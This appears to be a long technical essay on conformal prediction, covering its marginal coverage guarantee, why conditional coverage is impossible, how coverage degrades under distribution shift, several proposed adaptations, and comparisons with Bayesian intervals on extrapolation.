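The proof uses no prior and assumes nothing about the noise or the quality of the model. A bad model makes the sets larger without lowering their coverage, so reaching the target coverage is no evidence that a model has learned anything. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even if the scores are random noise, the sets will be random selections of labels, large enough to reach the target. With ten labels and a target of 90%, such a set would contain about nine of them.

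The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For any particular set, the long-run coverage may be somewhat higher or lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for independent cases without ties, this coverage follows a known distribution with a variance of about $\alpha(1 - \alpha)/(n + 2)$. At a target of 90%, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and just under 1 point with 999.

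### An average over inputs

The rank argument treats the new input as a random draw, so the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it applies to average coverage over all inputs. Suppose the prediction sets always miss the true answer for 5% of inputs and contain it 94.7% of the time for the rest. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 94.7%, or about 90%, so a 90% guarantee still holds.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who uses 95% intervals to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

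Rare inputs have even less protection than young patients. If a kind of input makes up one case in 10,000, the prediction sets could miss the answer for every such input and lower overall coverage by only 0.01 percentage points. A developer who measured overall coverage on a large test set from the same source would not notice.

Part of the problem can be solved simply, by dividing the inputs into groups beforehand and computing a separate threshold from the calibration cases in each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage then reaches the target in every group. In the earlier example, small and large flats would each get 90% coverage.

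At that target, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite threshold. Suppose the person who measured a material between 0 and 100 degrees had set up a separate group for temperatures above 100. That group would have no calibration cases, so for 300 degrees the method would return every possible strength. This range is valid but uninformative, and the method returns it only because the group was defined in advance.

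### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

The ideal would be conditional coverage, at least 90% at each particular input:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each individual input for every distribution when the inputs vary continuously. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof in their book.

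Suppose a method guaranteed 90% conditional coverage for every data source, and someone applied it to 1,000 measurements. The argument works for any input and any answer, however absurd, such as a temperature of 50 degrees and a strength of a million units. A slightly altered source could produce exactly this pair one time in a million and otherwise behave like the original. The original source gives any exact temperature a probability of zero, so under the altered source a measurement at exactly 50 degrees always shows a million units. The guarantee also covers the altered source, so with data from that source, the method's prediction set at 50 degrees must contain a million units with a probability of at least 90%.

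But the probability that 1,000 measurements from the altered source include the strange pair is at most 0.001. Without that pair, the measurements can't be used to tell the two sources apart. So the method must also include a million units with a probability of at least 89.9% on data from the original source. Making the strange pair even rarer brings this lower bound up to 90%.

The same reasoning applies to every other answer, so the prediction interval must have infinite length at least 90% of the time, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. A method that ignored the data and returned the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would do as well. The intervals must be infinite this often even on smooth, well-behaved data, because the method has to guard against every possible spike there too.

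Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker requirement, coverage of $1 - \alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to raise the overall target to $1 - \alpha\delta$. For 95% coverage in every group of at least a tenth of the population, the overall target would be 99.5%. The sets then miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can meet the requirement with an essentially smaller average width.

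If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best 95% interval has a margin of 1.96. Requiring 95% coverage within every group that makes up a tenth of the population raises the average margin to at least 2.81. For groups that make up a thousandth, it rises to at least 4.06. The margin grows without limit as the groups get smaller. Out-of-distribution inputs are the extreme case, since their share of the population is close to zero.

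*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median answer at a particular input. Researchers usually get around them by assuming that the relation between input and answer is smooth. Measurements at 49 and 51 degrees then help estimate the answer at 50, and conditional coverage becomes achievable as the data grow. The assumption helps much less at 300 degrees if there are no measurements nearby.

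### When new cases come from a different source

The theorem also requires the new case to come from the same source as the calibration cases. If it doesn't, a simple bound on the lost coverage uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

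The derivation in Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, takes a few lines. Let $P$ be the distribution of the calibration cases and $Q$ that of the new ones. For a case $(x, y)$, let $h(x, y)$ be the probability, over random calibration sets from $P$, that the prediction set for $x$ contains $y$. Coverage on the old distribution is the average of $h$ under $P$, and coverage on the new one is its average under $Q$. Since $h$ always lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most the total variation distance. Therefore

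$$P_Q\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q)$$

Coverage can fall by almost as much as the bound allows. In *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, Zou and Liu (2024) simulated a case in which the inputs and the average answer at each input stayed the same and only the noise level changed. Over 1,000 runs, coverage fell below the target at all six levels they tried.

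For example, suppose the model is perfect and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, so the 90% margin settles at 1.64. If the standard deviation of the noise then doubles, the total variation distance is 0.32, and the bound guarantees at least 58% coverage. The actual coverage is 59%.

Changing the mix of familiar inputs can reduce coverage even more. In the earlier camera example, night scenes made up 5% of the training data and 60% of later images. If day and night scenes each look the same as before, the distance is 0.55 and the bound guarantees only 35% coverage. Suppose the night scenes are the 5% of inputs for which the sets always miss. Coverage then falls from 90% to 0.4 × 94.7%, or 38%. The sets already failed at night before the mix changed, but the 90% average didn't show it. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that conditional coverage would protect against every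 covariate shift, but the impossibility result rules out that protection too.

If all new inputs lie outside the support of the calibration distribution, the distance is 1, because the event "the input lies in that support" has probability 1 under the calibration distribution and 0 under the new one. The bound then guarantees only that coverage is at least −10%, which is true of any method. Zou and Liu note that a guarantee for arbitrary new distributions is impossible unless the prediction set always contains every label. The new distribution could consist of a single input with a single answer, and the prediction set would have to contain that answer whatever it was.

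Coverage can still hold where the guarantee does not apply. Whether a prediction set contains the true answer depends only on that answer's score, so coverage stays the same if the distribution of scores does. Suppose a new camera adds a thin white border to every photograph, and the classifier ignores borders. Every image now lies outside the support of the original distribution, but the scores and the coverage are unchanged.

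Several papers therefore use measures of shift that can be less pessimistic. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds the change in coverage by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores, known as the Kolmogorov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) derives similar bounds and notes that such distances are often much smaller than total variation. But computing the new scores requires the correct answers for the new inputs, so in a region where nobody has measured anything, neither the tighter bound nor the coverage is known.

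Ordinary inputs can also shift enough to matter. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) applied ordinary conformal prediction to records of electricity use in Australia, which drift over time. Coverage fell far below the 90% target over a long stretch. The paper proves a bound on the lost coverage when each calibration case may come from a different distribution. The loss is at most the total variation distance that results from swapping a calibration case with the new one, averaged over the calibration cases. Old records that no longer resemble the present make this average large, so the paper gives them less weight.

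### What the sets look like far from the data

With the residual score, the interval has the same width at every input. Suppose the true average strength of the material at $t$ degrees is $100 - 0.001t^2$ units, and a ReLU network has learned this curve perfectly between 0 and 100 degrees. Beyond 100 degrees, its predictions follow a straight line with the slope they had at 100, as Xu and colleagues found such networks tend to do. The noise is normal, and the 90% interval extends 2 units on either side of the prediction.

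| Temperature | Prediction | True average | 90% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 degrees | 90 | 90.0 | 88 to 92 | 90% |
| 120 degrees | 86 | 85.6 | 84 to 88 | 88% |
| 145 degrees | 81 | 79.0 | 79 to 83 | 49% |
| 160 degrees | 78 | 74.4 | 76 to 80 | 9% |
| 200 degrees | 70 | 60.0 | 68 to 72 | 0% |
| 300 degrees | 50 | 10.0 | 48 to 52 | 0% |

The interval at 300 degrees is as narrow as the one at 100, but it is 38 units too high. More calibration data from the old range would only make the estimate of the 2-unit margin more precise.

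Other scores let the width vary with the input. One divides the residual by the model's estimate of the noise at that input, which gives the interval $f(x) \pm \hat{q}\,\hat{\sigma}(x)$. Its width far from the data depends on how $\hat{\sigma}$ extrapolates, and that extrapolation was unreliable in Miani's experiment with digit images.

Another popular score uses two trained curves, one meant to have 5% of answers below it and the other 5% above it. Conformal prediction then moves both curves outwards or inwards by the same amount. If the curves become straight lines far from the training data, they may spread apart or cross. Suppose they are 4 units apart at 100 degrees and approach each other by 0.1 units per degree, while the correction adds 0.5 units on each side. The interval then has zero width at 150 degrees and is empty beyond that. The coverage theorem still holds for this score,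 because it applies only to inputs like those in the calibration set.

For classifiers, the outcome can be worse than a constant width, because the prediction set can shrink to a single label far from the training data. Under the conditions of Hein and colleagues' theorem, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost any ray. With the simple score, the prediction set contains the labels whose probability is at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If the threshold $\hat{q}$ is between 0 and 1, the top label's probability eventually exceeds both $\hat{q}$ and $1 - \hat{q}$ along such a ray. The top label is then in the set, and every other label is excluded because their probabilities sum to less than $1 - \hat{q}$.

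In the earlier two-class network, the class scores differ by $0.5\alpha - 1$ when the input is scaled up by a factor $\alpha$ (here a measure of distance, not an error rate). With a threshold of 0.8, the prediction set contains both labels at a factor of 4, where the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At a factor of 10, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, and the set contains only one label, as it does at all larger factors. A valid procedure can therefore give its smallest prediction sets where the training data provide the least evidence about the correct label.

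The problem also affects images with pixel values in the normal range. With a threshold of 0.8, nearly all of Hein and colleagues' high-contrast noise images would get a prediction set with exactly one label.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a more refined score, which adds up the probabilities of the labels from the most likely one down to the true one. The prediction set includes labels in that order until their total probability reaches the threshold. This spreads coverage more evenly between easy and hard images, but the set still contains only one label if the top probability alone reaches the threshold.

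The choice of score matters more if the network's output drifts towards a constant, as Kang and colleagues observed for many shifted images. Suppose a digit classifier gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. With the simple score and a threshold of 0.8, a digit needs a probability of at least 0.2 to be included, so the set is empty. With a threshold of 0.95, a digit needs only 0.05, so the set contains all ten, as it does with the refined score at the same threshold. Either an empty set or a full one could serve as a warning, but which one appears depends on a threshold set for ordinary images.

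Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal prediction is equivalent to a statistical test, which explains why it misses inputs far from the training data. For each candidate answer, the test uses only the score to check whether the new input with that answer would fit in among the calibration cases, and it keeps the answers that pass. With the residual score, an answer equal to the model's prediction scores zero, the best possible, so it passes however unusual the input is. Only a score that depends on how unusual the input is could change this, and one way to build such a score is from a Bayesian model's epistemic uncertainty.

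### A promise about a population

Defenders of conformal prediction can reply that none of this contradicts its guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates state the guarantee for a new case "from the same distribution" as the calibration data, and Angelopoulos and colleagues say the method measures a model's uncertainty on "the current data distribution". The guarantee concerns how often prediction sets contain the true answer across a stated population. A factory that inspects the same product with the same camera every day may have such a population. If one image in a hundred is blurred, both in the calibration set and in use, the blurred images count towards the 90% like any others. "Distribution-free" means that the distribution can be anything, as long as calibration and use share it.

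This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem is misleading. The conformal assumption is also easy to state, and people can partly test it by labelling some recent cases and counting how often the prediction sets contain the correct answer.

The reply is weaker as a defence of how people use the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend reading a set's size as a sign of the model's certainty. That is reasonable for inputs like the calibration cases if the score is good, but even there the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A hospital might accept a diagnosis automatically when the set contains one label and send the scan to a doctor when it contains several. If a faulty scanner produces images with extreme pixel values, and the classifier reacts to them as Hein and colleagues' networks did to high-contrast noise, nearly all of those scans will get a one-label set and won't be sent to a doctor.

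## Can conformal prediction be adapted to a changed distribution?

Conformal prediction can be adapted if something is known about how the distribution has changed. Zou and Liu noted that under an arbitrary new distribution, only a set containing every label is guaranteed to include the correct one. Every adaptation therefore needs extra information: calibration data wherever the new inputs fall, a limit on the size of the change, labelled data from several sources, or the correct answers to earlier predictions. This information usually doesn't cover inputs from a region where nobody has data. For those inputs, some methods return every possible answer, while others return an ordinary-looking interval that gives no sign of the problem.

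### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapt the method to covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration cases of a kind that has become more common. The weight $w(x)$ of an input is its density in the new data divided by its density in the old. For a new input $x$, each calibration case receives the share

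$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{w(X_1) + \dots + w(X_n) + w(x)}$$

and the new input's own share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach $1 - \alpha$. With equal weights this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

The proof differs from the rank argument only in the probability that each case is the new one. Suppose someone sees all $n + 1$ cases without knowing which is new. If the cases are exchangeable, this probability is $1/(n+1)$ for each case. Under covariate shift, it is the case's share of the total weight, so using these shares again gives coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$.

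In the camera example, night scenes rise from 5% to 60% of the images, so each night image has a weight of 12 and each day image a weight of 0.42. Among 1,000 calibration images, the 50 night images account for 60% of the total weight. If every night score is higher than every day score, the threshold has to rise until it covers all the day images and about 83% of the night images. This gives 90% coverage overall, compared with 38% without the weights.

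The threshold now depends mostly on 50 images, so it is less stable. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 136 instead of 1,000.

Suppose that 1,000 calibration cases each have weight 1 and a new input has weight 200. The new input's share of the total weight is 200/1,200, or 0.167. The calibration cases' combined share is 0.833, which is less than 0.9, so no finite score reaches a 90% target and the method returns every possible answer. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the general rule that the threshold is infinite exactly when the calibration cases' combined share is below $1 - \alpha$. In this example, that happens when the new input's weight is above 111.

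The ratio is undefined where the old density is zero and the new one isn't, and the theorem excludes this case. If the weight were treated as infinite, the new input's share of the total weight would be 1, and the method would return every possible answer. That is the right response for a material at 300 degrees that nobody has measured above 100. But treating the weight as infinite requires knowing that the old density there is zero.

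### When the weights are estimated

In practice nobody knows the ratio exactly, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from a batch of new inputs. The new inputs don't need labels. If the two sets are the same size, an input that the classifier assigns to the new batch with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. In each of 5,000 trials, they split the data at random, fitted a linear model, and created a shifted test set by resampling some test cases more often than others. The target coverage was 90%.

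| Test data | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated weights | 91.0% |

This was an easy test. The inputs had only five dimensions, and the shifted cases came from the same collection as the calibration cases, so the two overlapped by design. Even so, one of the two classifiers, a random forest, gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore capped the probability at 0.99, which limited the weight to 99.

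The cap prevents numerical problems, but it can also remove the warning that an infinite interval would give. With 1,000 calibration cases of weight 1, an input with weight 99 has a share of 99/1,099, or about 0.09. Because this is below 0.1, the method returns a finite interval even if the classifier is certain that the input comes from a new distribution.

Recent work has focused on these extreme weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that classifier-based weights can vary wildly when old and new inputs barely overlap, and that estimating the two densities separately works badly when the inputs have many dimensions. It instead chooses weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the new inputs on average across a large family of features.

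Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, build the cap into the estimation of the weights and then raise the coverage target to correct for it. In one of their examples, the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the weight is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$, which grows without limit near zero. Capping the weights at $B$ removes $1/(4B)$ of the new distribution's probability. With a cap of 10, this is 2.5%, so a user who wants 90% coverage aims for 92.5%, plus an allowance for estimation error. With a cap of 2, it is 12.5%, which would push the target above 100%, so the prediction set would have to include every possible answer.

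Wang and Goel also tested the method on wildlife camera photographs of 182 species, with a coverage target of 80%. Each of 30 trials used 20 familiar camera locations and 20 new ones, with unlabelled photographs from the new locations used to estimate the weights. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target on average. Weighted prediction came close to it with or without the cap, and the capped version varied least between trials, but caps of 40 and 80 led to significant undercoverage. The correction also assumes that the chosen family of weight functions can represent the true ratio. If it can't, some undercoverage remains, and they have no way to estimate how much.

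*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that four times as much calibration data halves the random error in coverage, the usual rate, when the average squared weight over the old distribution is finite. This holds however large the largest weight is. In the camera example the average is 7.4, so 1,000 images count as about 136. For the weight $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ it is infinite. With weights that reach extreme values even more often, halving the error can take eight times as much data or more.

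A similar method handles label shift, where the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. Each weight then depends on the class rather than the input. When the class weights are unknown, *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) computes a region that probably contains them and builds prediction sets that allow for all the weights in that region. A class absent from the calibration data still has no usable weight.

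Even correct weights restore coverage only on average across the new distribution. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tests ordinary conformal prediction on a mixture of 90% ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 10% corrupted ones. Coverage was 90% on the mixture as a whole but lower on the kinds of images that the classifier often got wrong. The paper's methods improved coverage on those images without making the prediction sets larger.

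### Guarding against every change up to a limit

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) chooses a distance, called the radius, and sets the threshold high enough for every distribution of scores within that distance of the old one. It doesn't estimate the new distribution. The threshold is an ordinary quantile of the old scores, taken at a higher level than usual.

Zou and Liu work out the calculation for total variation distance, the simplest case. For a 90% target and a radius of 0.05, the method uses the 95th percentile of the scores. Beyond a radius of 0.1, more than a tenth of the new cases could have arbitrarily high scores, so only the set of all answers guarantees 90% coverage.

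Cauchois and colleagues mainly use the chi-squared divergence, the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1. For the camera example it is 6.4. With a radius that large, the robust method requires the 99.85th percentile of the old scores because it must cover the worst change of that size. Weighting needed only about the 99.2nd percentile because it takes into account that night scenes became more common.

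The choice of radius is the weak point. Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for large subsets on which coverage is poor, then choose a radius that restores coverage there. They call this method heuristic because it assumes future changes will resemble variation already in the data.

They tested the robust method on new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which other researchers had collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Ordinary conformal prediction sets contained the correct label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, with a target of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images, with a target of 90%. The robust sets contained the correct label more often and were not much larger. The new images closely resembled the old ones, so the test provides little evidence about how the method performs on less similar inputs.

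A radius of 0.05 in total variation widens the interval at every temperature from 2 units on either side of the prediction to 2.4. At 300 degrees, the prediction for the material is 40 units too high, so the interval still excludes the true value. A radius large enough to cover such errors would also make the intervals too wide to be useful at temperatures like those in the training data.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the user specify the possible shifts more precisely by picking a family of density ratios. The method achieves approximately the target coverage for every shift in that family. The ratios must stay below a fixed bound, which again excludes inputs from outside the support of the old distribution.

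### Trusting recent cases more

When data arrive in order and change gradually, recent cases are the best guide. The fixed-weight method of Barber and colleagues sets the weights in advance, for example by making each case count 1% less than the one after it. The method doesn't require the relation between input and answer to stay the same, and if nothing has changed, the ordinary guarantee still holds.

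Their bound on the lost coverage shows how long recovery from a sudden change can take. If the cases are independent, and the distribution changed $k$ cases ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most $0.99^k$. This limit is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 1 percentage point after 460.

On the Australian electricity records, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 85.2% coverage against a target of 90%, and the weighted version averaged 89.0%. Also giving recent records more weight when fitting the prediction model brought coverage to 89.3%, with narrower intervals than the ordinary method's. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the records into random order, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, which confirms that drift had caused the loss of coverage.

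The weights depend on a case's place in the sequence, not on how unusual the new input is. For a 90% target, the method returns every possible answer only if the earlier cases' weights total less than 9. Otherwise, a measurement at 300 degrees gets an interval based on recent errors at familiar temperatures.

### Several training domains

Labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals or cameras, show how much the scores vary between sources. Zou and Liu use such data to reach at least the target coverage on any mixture of those sources. In its simplest form, their method computes a threshold for each source and uses the largest. If three hospitals need thresholds of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.2, a threshold of 2.2 gives at least the target coverage at each of them, and therefore in any mixture.

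Pooling the data would guarantee coverage only on average across the hospitals. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) studies the same situation and points out that weighting requires either the new subpopulation proportions or enough new data to estimate them.

A fourth hospital may not resemble any mixture of the first three. Zou and Liu therefore also cover distributions within a chosen radius of the mixtures, as Cauchois and colleagues do for a single distribution. They also correct for having only a sample from each source, which can make the prediction sets considerably larger. With two sources, 1,000 cases from each and a radius of zero, this correction raises the level from 90% to about 96%.

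In simulations where the noise level changed, the coverage of the corrected sets stayed above the target at all six levels tested. Zou and Liu ran no tests on real data because they did not know what radius to choose for existing datasets. If each source were a laboratory that had measured the material only up to 100 degrees, adding more laboratories would not help with predictions at 300 degrees.

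### Adjusting after each error

If the correct answer becomes known soon after each prediction, the method can respond to its own errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ with a working rate $\alpha_t$, which changes after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.001.

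This keeps average coverage close to the target without any assumption about the data. If the working rate falls to zero, the method returns every possible answer and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it reaches 1, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays within narrow limits. Because each miss lowers it by a fixed amount and each success raises it by a fixed amount, the decreases and increases must nearly cancel, which keeps the share of misses close to the target. Over 10,000 predictions with these settings, that share is within 1 percentage point of 10%.

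Average coverage can be on target even when the sets are useless. Suppose someone starts measuring the material at 300 degrees, where every prediction is 40 units off, and keeps the model and the 1,000 calibration cases unchanged. The first 12 intervals all miss. After that, the method repeats a cycle of nine sets that contain every possible strength, followed by one finite interval that misses. Coverage in each cycle is exactly 90%, but no set is informative. Adding the new measurements to the model's training data would solve this, but 300 degrees would then no longer be unfamiliar.

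The feedback also comes too late for isolated cases. One strange scan among 10,000 ordinary ones gets the threshold set by the ordinary ones. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it concerns an average over the stream. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds how closely the working rate follows the ideal one over shorter periods. Unlike an earlier result, this bound doesn't require knowing the size of the shift in advance.

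### Flagging an input and abstaining

Conformal methods can also test whether an input belongs with the calibration data at all. Barber and colleagues mention earlier work that uses them in this way to detect outliers and changes in a data stream. The test needs a score $a(x)$ that depends only on the input, such as its distance from the nearest training example. It compares the new input's score with those of $n$ calibration inputs:

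$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs with } a(X_i) \ge a(x)}{n + 1}$$

If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the chance that $u(x)$ is at most 0.01 is no more than 1%, by the same rank argument as before. If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, $u(x)$ is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A system that abstains at 0.01 or below would pass this input to a person. With fewer than 99 calibration inputs, $u(x)$ is always above 0.01, so the test can't flag any input.

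For the material, distance in degrees is an obvious score, and the test flags 300 degrees. For images, detection depends on finding a score that is high for unfamiliar ones. The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary inputs but does not ensure that the test detects unfamiliar ones. If the score is one minus a classifier's confidence, Hein and colleagues' high-contrast noise would mostly pass, because their classifiers were very confident about it.

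Abstaining on flagged inputs has little effect on ordinary ones. If the prediction sets miss 10% of ordinary inputs and the test flags 1%, the sets miss at most 10.1% of those that remain. But outliers can be so rare that most flagged inputs are false alarms. Among 10,000 ordinary scans and 10 faulty ones, a test at the 1% level flags about 100 ordinary scans, so even if it catches every faulty one, only about one in 11 flagged scans is faulty.

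An unfamiliar input that passes the test gets an ordinary prediction set with no coverage guarantee. Wang and Goel's stronger goal for future work is to divide the inputs into a region where coverage is almost exact and a remainder that makes up only a small part of the old distribution.

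## Which method does better when both face the same unfamiliar inputs?

Neither method is generally better on unfamiliar inputs. The better method is usually the one whose assumptions about the region without data happen to be true.

### A line that continues and a line that stops

Suppose someone takes 100 measurements at inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true relation is a straight line through the origin with slope 1, and each measurement has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The Bayesian model knows all of this except the slope, which gets a standard normal prior. The squares of the inputs add up to about 33, so the posterior variance of the slope is 1/(1 + 33.3), or 0.029. At an input $x$, the 90% credible interval extends on each side of the prediction by

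$$1.645\sqrt{1 + 0.029\,x^2}$$

The 1 under the root is the noise. The other term is the uncertainty about the slope, which matters more as $x$ grows.

The conformal method fits the same line by least squares and sets its margin on a large calibration set whose inputs also lie between −1 and 1. About 90% of the residuals there are below 1.65 in absolute value, so every interval has a margin of 1.65. The table gives coverage over repeated training sets.

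| Input | Bayesian margin | Bayesian coverage | Conformal margin | Conformal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 90% | 1.65 | 90% |
| 10 | 3.25 | 90% | 1.65 | 59% |
| 100 | 28.1 | 90% | 1.65 | 8% |

The least-squares slope is typically off by about 0.17. At an input of 1 this hardly matters, but at 100 it shifts the prediction by 17 units, ten times the conformal margin.

The Bayesian interval widens far from the training data because it allows for error in the slope, which doesn't require a prior. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020) uses the textbook interval for a fitted line as one of its baselines. That interval has no prior but widens for the same reason, and its margin at 100 would be 28.5 in this example. A conformal score that divided each residual by the Bayesian standard deviation would also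 give a margin of about 28. A prior can reduce coverage if it makes the true slope very unlikely. With a standard normal prior and a true slope of 5, the Bayesian interval's coverage at 100 would fall to 78%, while the textbook interval's would stay at 90%.

Now suppose the true curve rises to 1 at an input of 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 100, the Bayesian line predicts about 97, plus or minus 28, but the true average is 1. Both the Bayesian and conformal intervals practically always miss the answer.

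A Gaussian process with a local kernel, a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 1 does well here. At an input of 100, its prediction has returned to the prior, so its interval is 0 plus or minus $1.645\sqrt{1+1}$, or 2.33. New measurements there average 1, and 91% of them fall inside the interval. If the line had continued, the measurements would be near 100 and the interval would always miss them.

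| True curve beyond 1 | Conformal, around the line | Bayesian line | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 8% | 90% | 0% |
| Stays at 1 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The choice of model matters more here than the choice between Bayesian and conformal intervals. On the flat curve, a conformal margin of about 1.65 around the Gaussian process's predictions would cover roughly three quarters of new measurements. But the two curves are identical between −1 and 1, so held-out data from that range can't show which model to use.

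### Comparisons that include extrapolation

Haußmann and colleagues ran a similar test with neural networks. They compared a Gaussian process, a network with conformal intervals, a variational Bayesian network and a repulsive ensemble, whose training pushes its members towards different predictions. All four learned a one-dimensional curve from data in a limited range. Every method's coverage was close to the stated level on test points inside that range, but clearly departed from it when the test also included points outside the range. The errors, divided by each method's stated standard deviation, were also more spread out than they should have been.

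Their half-moon classification test ranks the methods, but only on familiar inputs and without a conformal method. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, is better when lower, and it ranks the methods in much the same order as their calibration errors did. Scores range from 0.047 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to 0.063 for a single network. They varied by 0.007 to 0.010 between random seeds, so only the larger gaps between methods are informative.

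*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a coverage target of 95%. It tested each method on a random split of familiar data, a "soft" shift towards one end of the range, and a "hard" shift. For five datasets, the hard shift was extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than 28 days from data on younger specimens. In the other two, the inputs looked familiar but their relation to the value being predicted changed: jet engines developed a new kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor entered its first winter.

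The table shows average coverage for seven of the methods. Width is a share of the full range of answers in the dataset.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
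| Split conformal, decision trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile curves, decision trees | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |

Under the hard shift, the four Bayesian and ensemble methods average 62% and the three conformal methods 60%. Lawal and colleagues also compared the 11 methods that always return a finite interval, using a score that combines coverage and width. They found no consistent ranking (p = 0.63), but with seven datasets the test could detect only large differences.

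The type of shift mattered more than the method. Coverage averaged 46% across those 11 methods on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. It fell most where the predictions got much worse. The typical error grew 1.4-fold for a power plant's output and 70-fold for the resistance of yacht hulls at high speed. On the yachts, every method based on decision trees covered 0% of cases, and even the conformal Gaussian process covered only 32%.

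Two of the three conformal methods in the table use decision trees, so the table partly compares trees with other models. A tree predicts a constant beyond the last training value. In one dataset, the heating needs of buildings rise with the share of glazing, and the training data stopped at 25%. At 40%, the true average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. Two tree-based models, one of them conformal, predicted 22.8, the same as at 25%. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. The Gaussian process moved back towards its prior mean, predicting 21.9, and widened its interval. For every tree-based method, conformal or not, the intervals contained the true value for at most 4% of these buildings.

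The Gaussian process's results depended just as heavily on its kernel. On data from a ship's propulsion system, intervals from a very smooth kernel contained every true answer under the hard shift, but they were twice as wide as the full range of answers. When Lawal and colleagues instead chose the kernel by its performance on familiar data, coverage fell to 80%. On the heating data, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across all the methods they tuned, improvement on familiar data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvement under the hard shift.

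Intervals that widen far from the training data help little when the new inputs resemble that data. In one run on the air-quality data, the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of the hours in each month from December to March, while the conformal quantile method covered 86% to 93%.

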